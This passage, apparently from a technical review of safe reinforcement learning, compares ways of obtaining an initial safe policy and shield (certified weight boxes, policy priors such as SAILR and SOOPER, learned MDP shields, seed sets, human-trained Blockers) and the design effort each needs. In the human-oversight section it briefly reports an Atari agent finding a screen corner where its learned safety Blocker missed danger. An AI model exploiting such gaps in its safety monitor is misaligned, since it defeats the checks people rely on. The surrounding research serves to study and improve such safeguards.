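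The method then looks for the largest box of weights around the original network in which this condition holds for every listed state. It passes intervals through the network to find the lowest combined probability that any weights in the box could produce. If a weight leaves the box during training on the new task, the method moves it back to the edge. Every network in the box is safe on the old task, so the agent needs no shield for that task afterwards.

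Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses ice with holes in it, and the holes are in different places in the second task. They compared their method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights important for the first task. The table shows averages over ten runs on a 4-by-4 grid, after training on the second task.

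| Training on the second task | First task: risky states handled safely | First task: safe episodes | Second task: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Restricted to the certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After unrestricted training, the agent chose safely in 88% of the risky states, but only a tenth of its episodes were safe, because one wrong choice on its usual route makes an episode unsafe. The certified box prevented this without reducing performance on the second task. On larger grids, the first task stayed perfectly safe, and performance on the second fell slightly at 8 by 8.

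The method needs a finite list of states, and the boxes may become very small for larger networks. Its labels also cover only the next step. The method assumes that every risky state has at least one safe action, which excludes situations such as a car already going too fast to stop. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a computed shield instead, which would cover steps further ahead.

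The original network must already be safe, or the algorithm stops without a result. In the experiments, the safe network came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the first task. The certificate covers only that task. In the second task, the holes have moved, and the method does not prevent the agent from falling into them while it learns, so the agent would still need a shield and an initial safe policy for the new lake.

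## Learning the first safe policy from data

A computed shield needs a model, a proved one needs equations of motion, and a hand-built controller needs an invariant set, which someone usually derives from the same equations. For many machines, nobody can write these down. An engineer may have no reliable equations for how a robot's feet slip on gravel or how drivers respond to a car that merges slowly. But they may have months of logs from human operators, a simulator that is roughly right, or recordings of people doing the task. Several research groups therefore try to learn the initial safe policy from data.

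Data helps by ruling out some of the environments the agent could be in. The methods differ in what they need before the agent's first action and in what they guarantee while it learns.

| Starting point | What the designer needs before the first action | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy prior | A cautious policy from offline data or simulation, and limits on the model's error | Expected total cost stays within a budget |
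| Learned model | At most a list of the possible transitions | None until the agent has enough data |
| Safe seed set | A few safe states and assumptions about how the environment varies between states | Safety with high probability, if the assumptions hold |
| Violations | Nothing | None |

### Starting from a cautious policy

One option is to obtain a cautious policy in advance and keep it as the fallback. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, require this policy to be safe from the initial state with high probability, but it need not earn any reward. Their algorithm, SAILR, lets the learner act until it proposes an action that is too risky compared with the fallback's choice, and then the fallback takes over. In the learner's training data, the episode ends at that point with a penalty of 1, so any standard learning algorithm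 can train the learner.

If the algorithm solves this training problem to within an error $\varepsilon$, the learned policy's failure probability exceeds the fallback's by at most $\varepsilon$, even after the designer removes the shield. But if the fallback fails in 1% of runs, the theorem never guarantees a failure rate below 1%, however much the agent learns.

The learned policy's reward falls short of the best safe policy's by at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}p + \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the probability that the shield would interrupt the best safe policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. If $p$ is 1%, the first term is 2, which is a small loss. If $p$ is 50%, the first term is 100, so any policy would satisfy the bound. An overcautious fallback can therefore make the reward guarantee useless without affecting the safety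 guarantee.

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, develops this idea further. It calls the cautious policy a prior. Each action has a cost, for example 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and the expected discounted total must not exceed a budget $d$. At step $t$, the shield executes the learner's action $a_t$ if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

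and otherwise the prior acts. The sum is the cost so far. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ now and following the prior from then on.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the discounted future cost is 3.5, the total is 9.5 and the learner may act. If it is 4.2, the total is 10.2 and the prior takes over. The learner can therefore visit places that the prior would avoid, as long as the prior could still finish the run within the budget.

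The pessimism comes from a learned model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. SOOPER computes $Q$ using the average prediction and adds a penalty to the cost, proportional to the uncertainty. This approximates the ideal $Q$, which is the cost under the worst model consistent with the data, because finding that model is intractable. In the theory, the penalty includes the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for a discount factor of 0.99. Unfamiliar states therefore have a very high estimated cost, and the prior takes over early. As the agent gathers data, the penalty shrinks and the shield allows more.

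The learner trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends when the shield would call the prior, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that state. It therefore learns to avoid the prior only where it can do better. In SAILR and similar methods, the designer must choose this final reward. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which makes the model more accurate and enlarges the set of policies the shield accepts. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the average reward lost per episode compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods explored for safety first and for reward later, so they could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring for safety.

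All of this depends on the theory's assumption that the prior policy meets the cost limit under every model that the designer's initial knowledge allows. If that knowledge comes from a simulator, these models are the ones that differ from the simulator by no more than a known "sim-to-real gap". For example, if a simulated car brakes at 4 m/s² and the gap is 1 m/s², the prior policy must be safe at 3 m/s². If the knowledge comes from a log, the models are those consistent with the recorded data, and training penalizes the policy for leaving the situations that the log covers.

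### How the prior performed in practice

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two common algorithms for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual method, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. All four started from the same prior. In five simulated tasks, the prior came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, and learning continued with the right ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks and did at least as well as any other algorithm that stayed within it.

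In another task, SOOPER had to swing up a pole on a cart using only 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images. It again met the limit and came close to the best possible reward. In a separate task, the prior policy was trained entirely on a log of two million transitions. This policy met the constraint and earned a nontrivial reward, and SOOPER improved on it without exceeding the limit.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a point behind three tyres without touching them. The controller ran at 60 Hz, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, the car's average reward rose to roughly twice that of the prior policy, and the car met the cost constraint throughout. This is good evidence that an imperfect simulator can supply a usable starting policy, at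 least for a small car on an obstacle course.

The guarantee is weaker than the one from a safety game. A limit on expected cost allows individual runs to exceed the limit as long as the average does not. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the agent may collide early in one run out of ten. Discounting weakens the guarantee further because later collisions count less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the total. The paper lists constraints that hold with high probability in particular states as future work.

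The theorem also requires a model whose error bounds are correct everywhere, and it assumes known limits on how complex the dynamics are and how quickly they change. The experiments instead used an ensemble of neural networks and took their disagreement as the uncertainty. This seems to have worked well, but networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the method than for the theorem.

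### Estimating a model from the agent's own experience

Some researchers build the shield from the agent's observations, without a prior. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) start with no knowledge of the environment's transitions. The designer supplies a safety specification and a function that reduces each state to its safety-relevant features. In their grid worlds, those features are the type of ground under the agent and the directions of any adjacent pits.

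The agent trains for 1,000 episodes and records what happens. A program arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree whose continuations don't differ significantly, and turns the observed frequencies into probabilities. A standard tool computes a shield from the resulting Markov decision process (MDP). The agent trains for another 1,000 episodes with this shield, and the cycle repeats.

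The shield blocks an action if its probability of avoiding the pits over the next two steps is less than 95% of the safest action's. For example, if the safest action has a probability of 0.98, the shield blocks any action with a probability below 0.931.

The designer must decide how the shield should treat actions that the agent has never tried in a given situation. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that such an action leaves the agent's safety unchanged, so the shield usually permits it. For the final shield, they recommend treating untried actions as violations instead. Doing this from the start would have prevented exploration. The first shield comes from a model with a single state that no action changes, so it permits every action for the first 1,000 episodes.

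Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 grid worlds, made up of three layouts in eight sizes each. In the fourth-smallest world of one layout, the average return at first was about −100, the penalty for falling into a pit, so the agents were falling in almost every time. Adding the shield after 1,000 episodes did not stop the falls. Shielded agents began to reach the goal and have fewer accidents at around episode 7,000, and unshielded agents took about twice as long.

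The benefit was greatest in large worlds with few safety-relevant features. In the largest world of a second layout, shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not after 30,000. The shield made hardly any difference in the smallest worlds of this layout, where the learned model had more states than the world itself, or in the third layout, where the agents found safe paths without help.

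Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations to learn what is unsafe. Their shield reduces accidents but cannot prevent the first ones.

### Knowing which transitions are possible

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows at the start which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. As the agent gathers data, a program estimates an interval for each probability and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

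A shield can use the interval cautiously or optimistically. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper bound, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound, 10%, and allows it.

Before any data is collected, the cautious shield classes practically every action as too risky. It then uses a second rule, which allows actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best. This initial shield is crude but somewhat useful, because it can already use the known transitions to identify which actions can lead towards danger.

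A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it, because it treats untried actions the same as actions that have often failed. The method therefore lets the agent choose at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids, with probability 0.05 at each step. In experiments that restricted these random choices to permitted actions, agents failed to find better routes in two of the five environments.

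In most of the environments, agents with the learned shield had about as many violations during training as agents with a shield computed from the true probabilities. Unshielded agents generally had more. The table shows how often the final policy produced an unsafe episode for three intervals between shield updates. The shield's risk limit was 5% over the next 100 steps.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
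|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Walking around a predator | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Avoiding sinkholes | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Choosing between two roads | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flying near a gravity well | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

The aircraft policies exceeded the 5% limit at every interval. The other aircraft moves at random, so the agent needs more data to predict it, and the shield mostly used its second rule, which does not enforce the limit. The shield's caution also unexpectedly kept the agent on its usual route even when a less familiar one was better, because the usual route looked safer when the agent had more data about it.

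The length of the forecast also affected safety. One of the two roads is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a forecast of 75 steps or fewer, the agents took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, but no episodes were unsafe with a forecast of 100 steps or more.

These experiments used interval estimates that adapt quickly but have no statistical guarantee. The paper also tested intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence but need far more data. Suppose the designer accepts a 10% chance that at least one interval is wrong and divides it equally among 1,000 transitions. After 1,000 trials of an action in one state, each estimated probability is still uncertain by about 7 percentage points, more than the 5% limit. Reducing this to 1 point takes about 50,000 trials. Some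 of the shields built from Hoeffding intervals never became precise enough to be useful.

A list of possible transitions is the worst-case model $P^\#$ in the safety argument. A designer who has this list can solve a safety game before collecting any data. If the initial state is in the winning region, the agent can start with a strict shield, and estimating probabilities only lets it take more actions. The agent needs to learn the probabilities only when no policy is safe in the worst case, for example because it might slip at every step.

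A designer could also build the shield from an existing log before the agent acts, so that the agent always has a useful shield. However, the people or machines that produced the log may have acted unsafely.

### Growing a region from a few safe states

The designer can supply a safe seed set instead of a complete policy and let the agent extend it. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars. The rover knows where each movement will take it, but not the safety value $g(s)$ of each place $s$. It must stay in places where $g(s)$ is at least $h$, and it gets a noisy measurement of $g(s)$ at each place it visits. It starts in a set of places that the designer knows to be safe. Murali and colleagues assume this set because without it the rover could not certify any place as safe, and nothing would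 constrain its first action.

The rover can certify places it has not visited because the safety value cannot change too quickly. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most that the value can change per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is a lower bound on the value at a certified place $s'$, the rover can certify a new place $s$ when

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert \ge h.$$

With a threshold of 0, a lower bound of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the rover can certify every place within a distance of 0.3, since $0.6 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0$. It can then drive to the edge of this region and measure again. If the lower bound there is 0.4, the region extends by another 0.2. The region stops growing where the value gets too close to the threshold.

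The rover must also be able to enter a place from the region it has already certified and leave it through certified places. Otherwise, it might drop into a harmless hollow that it can leave only by dangerous slopes.

If the designer sets $L$ to 4 instead of 2, the rover can certify only half the distance from its first measurement. If the true constant is 4 and the designer sets $L$ to 2, the rover will certify places that may be unsafe.

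Earlier methods of this kind estimate the safety values with Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues use a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however many there are. However, the average includes measurements from other places, where the value may differ. With the settings from their first experiment, the uncertainty is about 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, but 0.08 of that 0.10 comes from the averaging, and more measurements don't reduce it.

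In the first experiment, on a random 20-by-20 grid, neither the new method nor its predecessor, SNO-MDP, entered an unsafe state, and both found similar rewards. The new method took more steps but far less computing time.

The second experiment used satellite data from a cratered area on Mars, divided into 40 by 40 cells. Slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe and covered about a sixth of the grid. The new method had no violations and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, while SNO-MDP had one violation and took 10.73 seconds. Murali and colleagues report that the new method certified nearly three times as many safe states, but their count of 1,979 exceeds the grid's 1,600 cells, so this comparison is unreliable.

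The experiments also used the same Lipschitz constant, 0.08, for the Martian terrain as for the random grid. If distance is measured in cells, this means the ground next to a cell with a slope of 29° must slope by at least 25°. That seems doubtful around a crater, so the theorem may not apply to this terrain, although the absence of violations is encouraging.

### Building an invariant set from data

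Hashimoto and colleagues also start from a seed set, but they don't assume the agent knows which states its actions lead to. They look for a probabilistic controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

Their main assumption is that the environment is a linear MDP. The designer chooses a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, which are numbers computed from the state and the action. The probability of landing in any set $A$ must then be a weighted sum of these features:

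$$\Pr(s' \in A) = w_1(A)\,\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d(A)\,\phi_d(s,a).$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The weights $w_1(A), \dots, w_d(A)$ are unknown but the same for every state and action. What the agent learns in one state therefore applies in others, and ordinary least squares can estimate the chance of remaining in a given set.

The algorithm resembles the computation of a winning region but uses estimates instead of a model. It starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe. For each state, it estimates the highest achievable probability of staying in the set for $N$ steps and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It removes the states where the result is below $1-\epsilon$ and repeats the calculation with the smaller set until no more states are removed.

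The central theorem covers a single pass for a set the designer fixed before seeing the data. The algorithm, however, uses the data to choose among many possible sets, so it may pick one that looks safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore describe repeated updates from the same data as a "practical data-driven shielding template", which needs a further argument before it can certify safety.

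In one proposed approach, the agent finds a candidate set using one dataset, then tests it on a fresh, independent dataset. The shield adopts the set only if it passes. The test data must not influence the learner, and every later update needs a new batch of data or a more complicated statistical correction.

At the start, this solution leaves data collection without the current shield's protection, because the policy that collects the fresh data must not depend on that shield if the test is to stay independent. The designer could use the original seed shield instead, but then most of the data would come from the small region that was already safe.

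The gap between theory and practice is wider for continuous states. The algorithm evaluates a grid of points, and the theorem subtracts a further correction from a probability to account for the states in between. Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a version of mountain car with 108 features and a grid of 6,000 points. For these features and this grid, the correction is more than 5, even under favourable assumptions about scaling, so the theorem would certify no states. The shield in the experiment did find a usable region, so it cannot have applied the full correction. The experiment also set the uncertainty margin with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical confidence level.

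The practical procedure nevertheless worked well. The table shows the results of 30 runs with each of two learning algorithms. A run counted as safe only if the car stayed within the permitted positions and speeds for all 4,000 steps.

| Learning algorithm | Safe runs, no shield | Safe runs, shield | Runs reaching the goal, no shield | Runs reaching the goal, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
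| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The shield made it slightly harder for SARSA to reach the goal, probably because the car has to build up speed near the edge of the permitted region. These results suggest that the theorem is far more cautious than necessary on this problem, but they do not establish how often the practical version would fail on other problems. The grid is also hard to extend to systems with more state variables. Mountain car has two, and a system with four would need 36 million points at a similar resolution.

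Even the theoretical guarantee covers a limited number of steps. In the simplest version ($N = 1$), the seed shield only has to keep the system inside the set at each step with probability $1-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the agent takes the full permitted risk at every step, it has a 63% chance of leaving the set within 1,000 steps. For larger $N$, the agent can lose the $N$-step guarantee even if it picks only permitted actions.

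### Learning from accidents

The remaining approach starts with no knowledge of what is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey train a shield on the agent's own failures. Whenever an action leads directly to an unsafe state, the program labels that action unsafe in the state where the agent took it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns to predict which other actions are unsafe.

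If the predicted risk of an action is too high, the agent must propose another. After a fixed number of rejected proposals, the agent executes the first of them, because there is no fallback policy. The program also trains a second policy on the rejected actions and uses it to correct the main one, so that the agent learns to avoid these actions even without the shield.

Dey and colleagues compared this method with a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that penalized each violation. Each episode ended at its first violation, so the number of failed episodes equals the number of violations.

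| Task | Failed episodes, PPO | Failed episodes, learned shield |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 813 of 1,510 (54%) | 715 of 1,408 (51%) |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,807 of 2,120 (85%) | 1,505 of 1,823 (83%) |
| Moon landing, discrete thrust | 552 of 1,108 (50%) | 421 of 1,144 (37%) |
| Moon landing, continuous thrust | 591 of 1,417 (42%) | 263 of 1,099 (24%) |

The learned shield reduced the number of accidents in every task, and by more than half in the last one, but the failure rate hardly changed in the two balancing tasks. This may be because the labels only cover the next step. When a pole is about to pass the permitted angle, it may be too late to push it either left or right, and the mistake happened several steps earlier. A shield that only learns about the last action cannot prevent that mistake.

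The threshold probably also contributed. Dey and colleagues set it to 1.00 for the cart and for continuous thrust, so the shield could block an action only when the forest classified it as dangerous with 100% confidence. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones. In the inverted pendulum task, a threshold of 0.9 gave the best safety and reward.

This approach is reasonable if an accident does little harm, as in a simulator or with a cheap robot that falls onto a mat, but unacceptable if the first accident destroys the machine or injures someone.

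### What replaces the initial assumption

Only the methods that accept accidents avoid assuming an initial safe policy. Tappler et al. and Dey et al. start without one, and their agents fail hundreds or thousands of times. A better learning algorithm could reduce this number but could not guarantee zero failures, because an agent with no prior knowledge cannot recognise the first fatal action before taking it.

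With policy priors, the designer no longer has to construct a safe controller, because software can train one, but must instead trust the error bounds of a simulator or a log. Engineers can check these bounds against measurements, which is an advantage over judging a neural network by inspection. The check is weakest in dangerous situations, where it matters most. Recording skids requires someone to risk them, and a log of careful driving contains almost no skids, so it provides little evidence of how far the model can be trusted once the car begins to slide.

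Seed sets can greatly reduce what the designer must know about safe behaviour. For example, a rover that can stand still needs only one safe cell. But the designer must also supply a Lipschitz constant or a list of features that holds for the whole environment. The early data cannot confirm that it does, because all of it comes from near the seed. Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shielding has a similar weakness, since it learns the dynamics from data but needs a fallback and an invariant set from the start.

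A designer can also combine the approaches by training a policy in a simulator, where the accidents can happen, and transferring it to the real machine as a prior. The race-car experiment shows that a policy from a simulator can be safe enough to start with on a small car. For a larger or more dangerous machine, the designer would need good evidence about the simulator's errors before the first real run.

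## How much work each approach leaves to the designer

Researchers who propose a source for the first safe policy usually argue that it leaves the designer little to do. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that someone has to build an abstraction, but they call the effort "well-spent" because most of their shielded agents also learned faster. Other groups say their methods avoid much of this work. A sceptic would reply that each method replaces the work it removes with other work.

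The comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues partly supports the sceptic, since all six families of methods in it need something before learning starts. Even constrained policy optimization, which uses no shield, needs a cost for each violation and a policy update that at least roughly respects the limits. For their own method, the designer must list the safe actions for each state in the seed set. This list is a small working shield, which the algorithm tries to enlarge.

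Methods that need input from the designer can differ greatly in how much work that input takes. A designer can write a "stand still" policy in a minute, while building a worst-case model of a walking robot might take months. The table compares the four views by what the designer has to supply and what changes later.

| | Computed from a model | Proved by an expert | Built by hand | Learned from data |
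|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Temporal-logic formula, sometimes with a risk limit | Formula about physical quantities | Set of unsafe states | Costs, labels or a safety threshold |
| Model | Finite abstraction | Differential equations with symbolic constants | Worst-case model | Simulator, features or smoothness limits, with error bounds |
| Fallback | None, since software derives it | An action that is always available, such as braking | A simple controller | A cautious policy or a seed set |
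| Proof | Automatic | Invariant and guided proof | Automatic for simple controllers | Statistical argument, often with untested assumptions |
| Data | None for a strict shield | None, though measurements can relax the shield | None | Logs, simulator runs or real accidents |
| Main skill | Formal modelling | Physics and theorem proving | Control engineering | Machine learning and statistics |
| New goal, same dangers | Keep the shield | Keep the proof | Keep the controller | Keep the cautious policy |
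| New safety rule | New formula, recompute | New invariant and proof | Verify again, perhaps with a new controller | New labels or costs, retrain |
| New environment | New model, recompute | New proof, unless only constants change | New model, and often a new controller | New data or new error bounds |

A new goal makes the least work for the designer. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the safety specification is independent of the learning objective. A delivery drone with a new destination can therefore keep its shield. If someone puts up a building on the route, the designer of a computed shield has to edit the map and recompute the shield. An expert's proof may still apply unchanged if it treats the positions of obstacles as symbols. Nothing guarantees that a policy trained on logs from the old route will be safe around the new building.

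The designer needs a model of the safety-relevant behaviour whichever verification technique they choose. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, provably safe methods do not apply without one. The survey also describes how designers commonly make the job easier by weakening the specification. For example, a self-driving car may only have to be "legally" safe, so that unavoidable collisions caused by other drivers do not count as violations.

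### Connecting a shield to the training code

The designer also has to connect the shield to the learner, which the table does not include. Feng and colleagues, for example, had to condense the agent's growing record of measurements into a few numbers, because a neural network cannot easily take an input of changing size.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Stefan Pranger and Bettina Könighofer, deals with this part of the job. Their earlier program, Tempest, computes shields for probabilistic environments, but users had to run it from the command line, parse the table it produced and write their own code to apply it. The new library, TempestPy, does this within Python, the language of most reinforcement learning experiments. Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and hostile agents. For these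 worlds, shielding takes three steps:

1. One command translates the environment into a model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems.
2. A "shield factory" takes the model and a safety property and calculates the risk of every action in every state. The property might concern the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the user might set the limit at 5%.
3. A wrapper around the environment tells the learning algorithm which actions the shield permits at each step.

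If the library includes the environment, the user does not have to write or even read the PRISM model. Otherwise, the user has to write the model and decide which details matter for safety. The user must also write a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of the model. For a robot with continuous position readings, this function has to round them to the model's cells. If the shield replaces actions instead of masking them, the user must also choose the replacement, although a fixed action such as braking may be enough.

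MiniGridSafe can generate its models because its environments are already complete formal descriptions. The designer of a grid world has specified every wall and slip probability, so the command only translates them into another notation. Nobody has written such a description of a real warehouse floor, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building faithful models "remains a formidable challenge". They plan automatic translations for other libraries, including the robotics simulator Isaac Lab. These would help people who train in simulation, but a designer who wanted a guarantee for the physical robot would still have to check that the simulator included everything the robot might do.

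They tested the workflow in two grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a risk limit of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to do this, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably. These results show that the tool works, but nobody timed users with and without it to measure how much time it saves. The current version also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

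When a model already exists, the designer can have little work left. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues shielded agents that play Atari games by using the game emulator itself to look a limited number of steps ahead. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games. The best existing agents violated most of these properties, and the shield improved their overall safety. This suggests that building the model takes more work than writing the specification, at least where dangers are as easy to name as they are in a video game.

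### Writing incomplete rules about actions

A designer could write down a few obviously bad actions instead of a model. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) build shields this way in *Safety through Permissibility*. They call an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to the best possible return. They assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, which makes all unsafe actions non-permissible. The designer lists some non-permissible actions, and the shield replaces any that the agent proposes. The list can be incomplete because the agent is supposed to learn the rest from experience.

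The rules in their three experiments are very short.

| Task | What the shield forbids | Replacement | Episodes to converge, with shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Moving the cart away from the side to which the pole is falling, once it leans more than 3° | The other push | 200 | Not within 500 |
| Keeping a car in its lane | Steering outwards when more than halfway from the centre to the edge | The same amount of steering in the other direction | 40 | Many more |
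| FlappyBird, a game of flying through gaps | Flapping above the gap, or not flapping below it | The other action | 1,550 | 1,750 |

Politowicz and colleagues also compared their shields with one computed from a safety game and one that simulates the future with a given model. Both did worse in the end, but the comparison is not a fair test of the three approaches. All the shields for the pole task used a safety definition that covered only the angle, so the safety-game shield was not required to keep the cart from going too far to one side, which also ends the episode. Their safety-game shield also credited rewards to the action the agent had proposed, not the one the shield executed, which they blame for some of its poor learning. For the lane task, they had to reduce that shield's steering to five discrete settings.

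Politowicz and colleagues state that their rules take "little time" to specify and that avoiding formulas, automata and a safety game saved significant implementation time. They support this by listing what each method requires, but their experiments measure episodes and rewards, not design time. The claim is plausible, since anyone who understands the pole task could write its rule in a few minutes.

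However, the rule guarantees less than the shield it replaces. Politowicz and colleagues argue that their shields guarantee correctness because the list of forbidden actions includes every unsafe one, but they also say that the list need not be complete. If it is incomplete, the guarantee covers only the listed actions. They acknowledge that the agent can still reach an unsafe state, for instance when a car turns too late to overcome its momentum. The designer saved time partly by not supplying an invariant set $K$, the hardest ingredient of the safety argument, and without it nothing ensures that a safe action will exist at the next step.

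Short rules can also be wrong. A car on the right side of its lane that already points sharply left may need to steer right to straighten up, but the lane rule forbids this. The printed formula for the pole also appears to contain a mistake. In the simulator used, a negative angle means that the pole leans left, so a designer who copied the formula would get a shield that forbids pushing the cart left when the pole is falling left, which is the push that would catch it. The paper's description in words gives the sensible rule, and the program probably used that rule too, since the results were good.

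### Reusing safeguards across tasks

A designer who expects many related tasks might accept more work at the start. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024), the designer still builds the safeguard by hand but reuses it across tasks. The safeguard is a finite-state machine that reads labels such as "lava" or "wood" and tracks whether the agent has broken a rule. It resembles the safety automaton in a computed shield, but the designer does not need a model of how the environment changes state.

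In a grid world based on the game Minecraft, training starts with two simple safeguards, which forbid falling into lava and approaching a monster called a creeper. Three more detailed safeguards follow. One permits contact with lava once the agent has taken wood to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. Another permits fighting the creeper once the agent has collected the materials for a sword. At each new stage, the agent starts from what it learned earlier, so it does not have to learn caution again.

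Over ten runs, agents that received this sequence violated the rules less often and earned more reward than agents that received only the final safeguard. Ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that penalizes states close to danger caused orders of magnitude more violations. In a test based on the shooting game Doom, the progressive method earned as much reward as ordinary learning and had the fewest violations of the methods tested.

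These safeguards penalize violations instead of blocking actions, so the method doesn't supply an initial safe policy. It can reduce the number of accidents, but it doesn't replace any column of the table above.

The saving in design work is also uncertain. For the Minecraft task, the designer wrote five safeguards, although the final one alone would have described the requirement. The other four save work if later tasks can reuse them, such as a new map with the same dangers. The method also needs a way to recognise lava and creepers in the agent's observations, much as Tappler and colleagues need a function to extract safety-relevant features. Omi and colleagues describe the design as manual but high-level, and did not measure how long it took.

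### Hours of human oversight

The clearest measurements of human time come from a different approach, which uses a person as the first shield. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play slowed-down Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate these decisions, took over. The designer only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and supply a safe substitute action, and needed no formula or model.

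In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, the agents caused none. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid a pursuing coyote, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier Blocker for this game had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found an unusual corner of the screen where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 labelled frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Without new labels, the Pong Blocker also worked for other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes.

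They estimate the time required as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such attempt. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Under this formula, the person has to watch a more careful agent for longer to collect the same number of examples, because it attempts fewer catastrophes. Once the Pong agent had learned to be careful, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have required about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

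*Look Before You Leap* (2021) reduced the oversight time by making catastrophes more common. It hid the penalty for hitting an obstacle, so the agent did not learn to avoid obstacles, and sometimes started the agent close to one. Oversight then took about 3 hours for each of two simple tasks and 5 hours for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. At 0.1 seconds per label, 3 hours is about 108,000 labels. These tricks are harmless in a simulator, but they would repeatedly put a real machine next to the hazard, with only a person's reactions to protect it.

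Human corrections can also be unreliable, which the hour counts don't reflect. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with robot teleoperation supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. This comparison measures progress on the task rather than safety, and people may recognise an imminent collision more reliably than a slow movement. A designer who relies on human oversight should still allow time to check the corrections.

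### Can designers read their own specifications?

All four views start from a statement of what must not happen, and advocates of formal methods often say that people can easily read and check such statements. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim in *STL* with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants read specifications in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but handles measured quantities and time limits, and judged whether every plan that met a given specification would win a game of capture the flag.

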